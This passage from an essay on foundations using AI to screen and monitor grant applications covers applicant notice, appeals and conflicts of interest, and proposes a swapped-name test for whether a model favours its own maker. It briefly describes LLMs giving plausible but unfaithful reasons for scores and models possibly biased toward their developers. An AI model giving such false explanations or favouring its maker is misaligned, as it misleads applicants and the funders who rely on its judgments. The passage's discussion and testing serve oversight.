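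Telling applicants about the AI takes almost no effort, and every funder should do it. But the notice has to be specific. Few of CRANE's applicants would have guessed from its warning that an AI would reject half of them without a person reading their applications. A funder should say at which stage the AI acts, whether it can reject anyone by itself, and who can overrule it.

Reasons are harder to provide. An LLM will write a fluent explanation for any score, but that explanation may not reflect how the score was produced, and it may be wrong, as MIT Solve's staff often found. A false reason can be worse than none if it leads a charity to redesign a good programme. The foundation could instead send the charity its score on each criterion and one factual point checked by a person, such as a missing budget line.

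The reasons given to grantees should also be the real ones. The NEH told grantees by letter that their grants no longer matched the agency's needs and priorities and failed to comply with the grant terms, but it did not mention the rationales in the spreadsheet. A grantee who answered the letter point by point would not have addressed the actual reasons for the decision.

The foundation could limit appeals to cases where the applicant shows that the AI got a fact wrong or missed part of the file. This would catch mistakes like the missing team information that tlevin noticed in Manival. If one in ten of the foundation's 220 rejected applicants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the appeals would take 11 hours in total. The staff would also learn about errors that their own checks had missed.

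A foundation owes more to people who already have a grant than to applicants. Several of the NEH's scholars had taken leave from their jobs because the grant required it, and then lost the money. A foundation that uses AI to monitor its grantees' progress should not let the AI stop a payment until the grantee has seen the evidence and had a chance to reply.

### When the model's maker has an interest

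Trustees must prevent their own interests from influencing a decision, and the Charity Commission extends this rule to the interests of people and organisations connected to them. The company that trained an AI adviser has financial interests that a grant could affect. Suppose the lead-poisoning foundation's trustees also fund work on AI, and a group applies for a grant to investigate the safety record of the company whose model scores the applications.

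No published test seems to show that models mark down their makers' critics, so the concern is mostly inference. It is reasonable because a company controls its model's training and could make the model favour the company, either secretly or by accident. *Value Leakage* also found that models shift factual estimates towards outcomes they prefer. The two closest observations point the other way. OpenAI's model ranked proposals written with OpenAI's own model last, and Anthropic's Claude gave ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, better odds of success than FutureSearch's forecaster did. But these are only two cases, and neither tested how a model scores its maker's critics.

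A funder could test fairly cheaply whether a model favours its own developer. She would take an application for a project that criticises an AI company, make copies that differ only in the company named, and have models from different companies score them.

| | Project criticises company A | Project criticises company B |
|---|---|---|
| Model from company A | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Model from company B | 6.4 | 6.4 |

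Company A's model scores the project 0.4 points lower when the project criticises company A. That alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because there might be less to investigate at company A. But company B's model gives both versions 6.4, so the gap between the two models is (6.1 − 6.5) − (6.4 − 6.4) = −0.4. This suggests that at least one of the models favours its maker, and a third company's model could help to show which. If company B's model had also scored the version criticising company A 0.4 points lower, there would be no sign of favouritism.

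The conflict is more direct when the funder has ties to the model's maker, as the OpenAI Foundation does to OpenAI. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the foundation announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, including local newsrooms, and called the fund "product-agnostic" because grantees may use any company's AI or none. This sensibly protects grantees' choice of tools, but it doesn't settle how the foundation should treat a newsroom that investigates OpenAI, or whether an OpenAI model should have any part in judging that newsroom.

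Anthropic shaped Claude's values, so if the company's founders asked Claude for advice on their own giving and it agreed with them about which causes matter, they might be hearing their own opinion repeated. They could also consult a rival's model or an evaluator with no connection to the company.

US tax law only partly addresses conflicts of interest in AI advice. It generally bars a private foundation from buying services from a company if the foundation's insiders own more than 35% of the voting power, but it lets the company provide them free, and a free model could still give biased advice.

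A rival company's model is also an imperfect solution, since its maker might gain from criticism of a competitor. Using a company's model can also expose confidential applications. For example, a safety researcher may propose a hidden test of whether a company's model deceives its users. If the funder sends that proposal to the same company's servers, the company could in principle learn about the test, and the test questions might end up in the training data. For applications like this, the funder should use an open-weight model on her own computer or have people read them.
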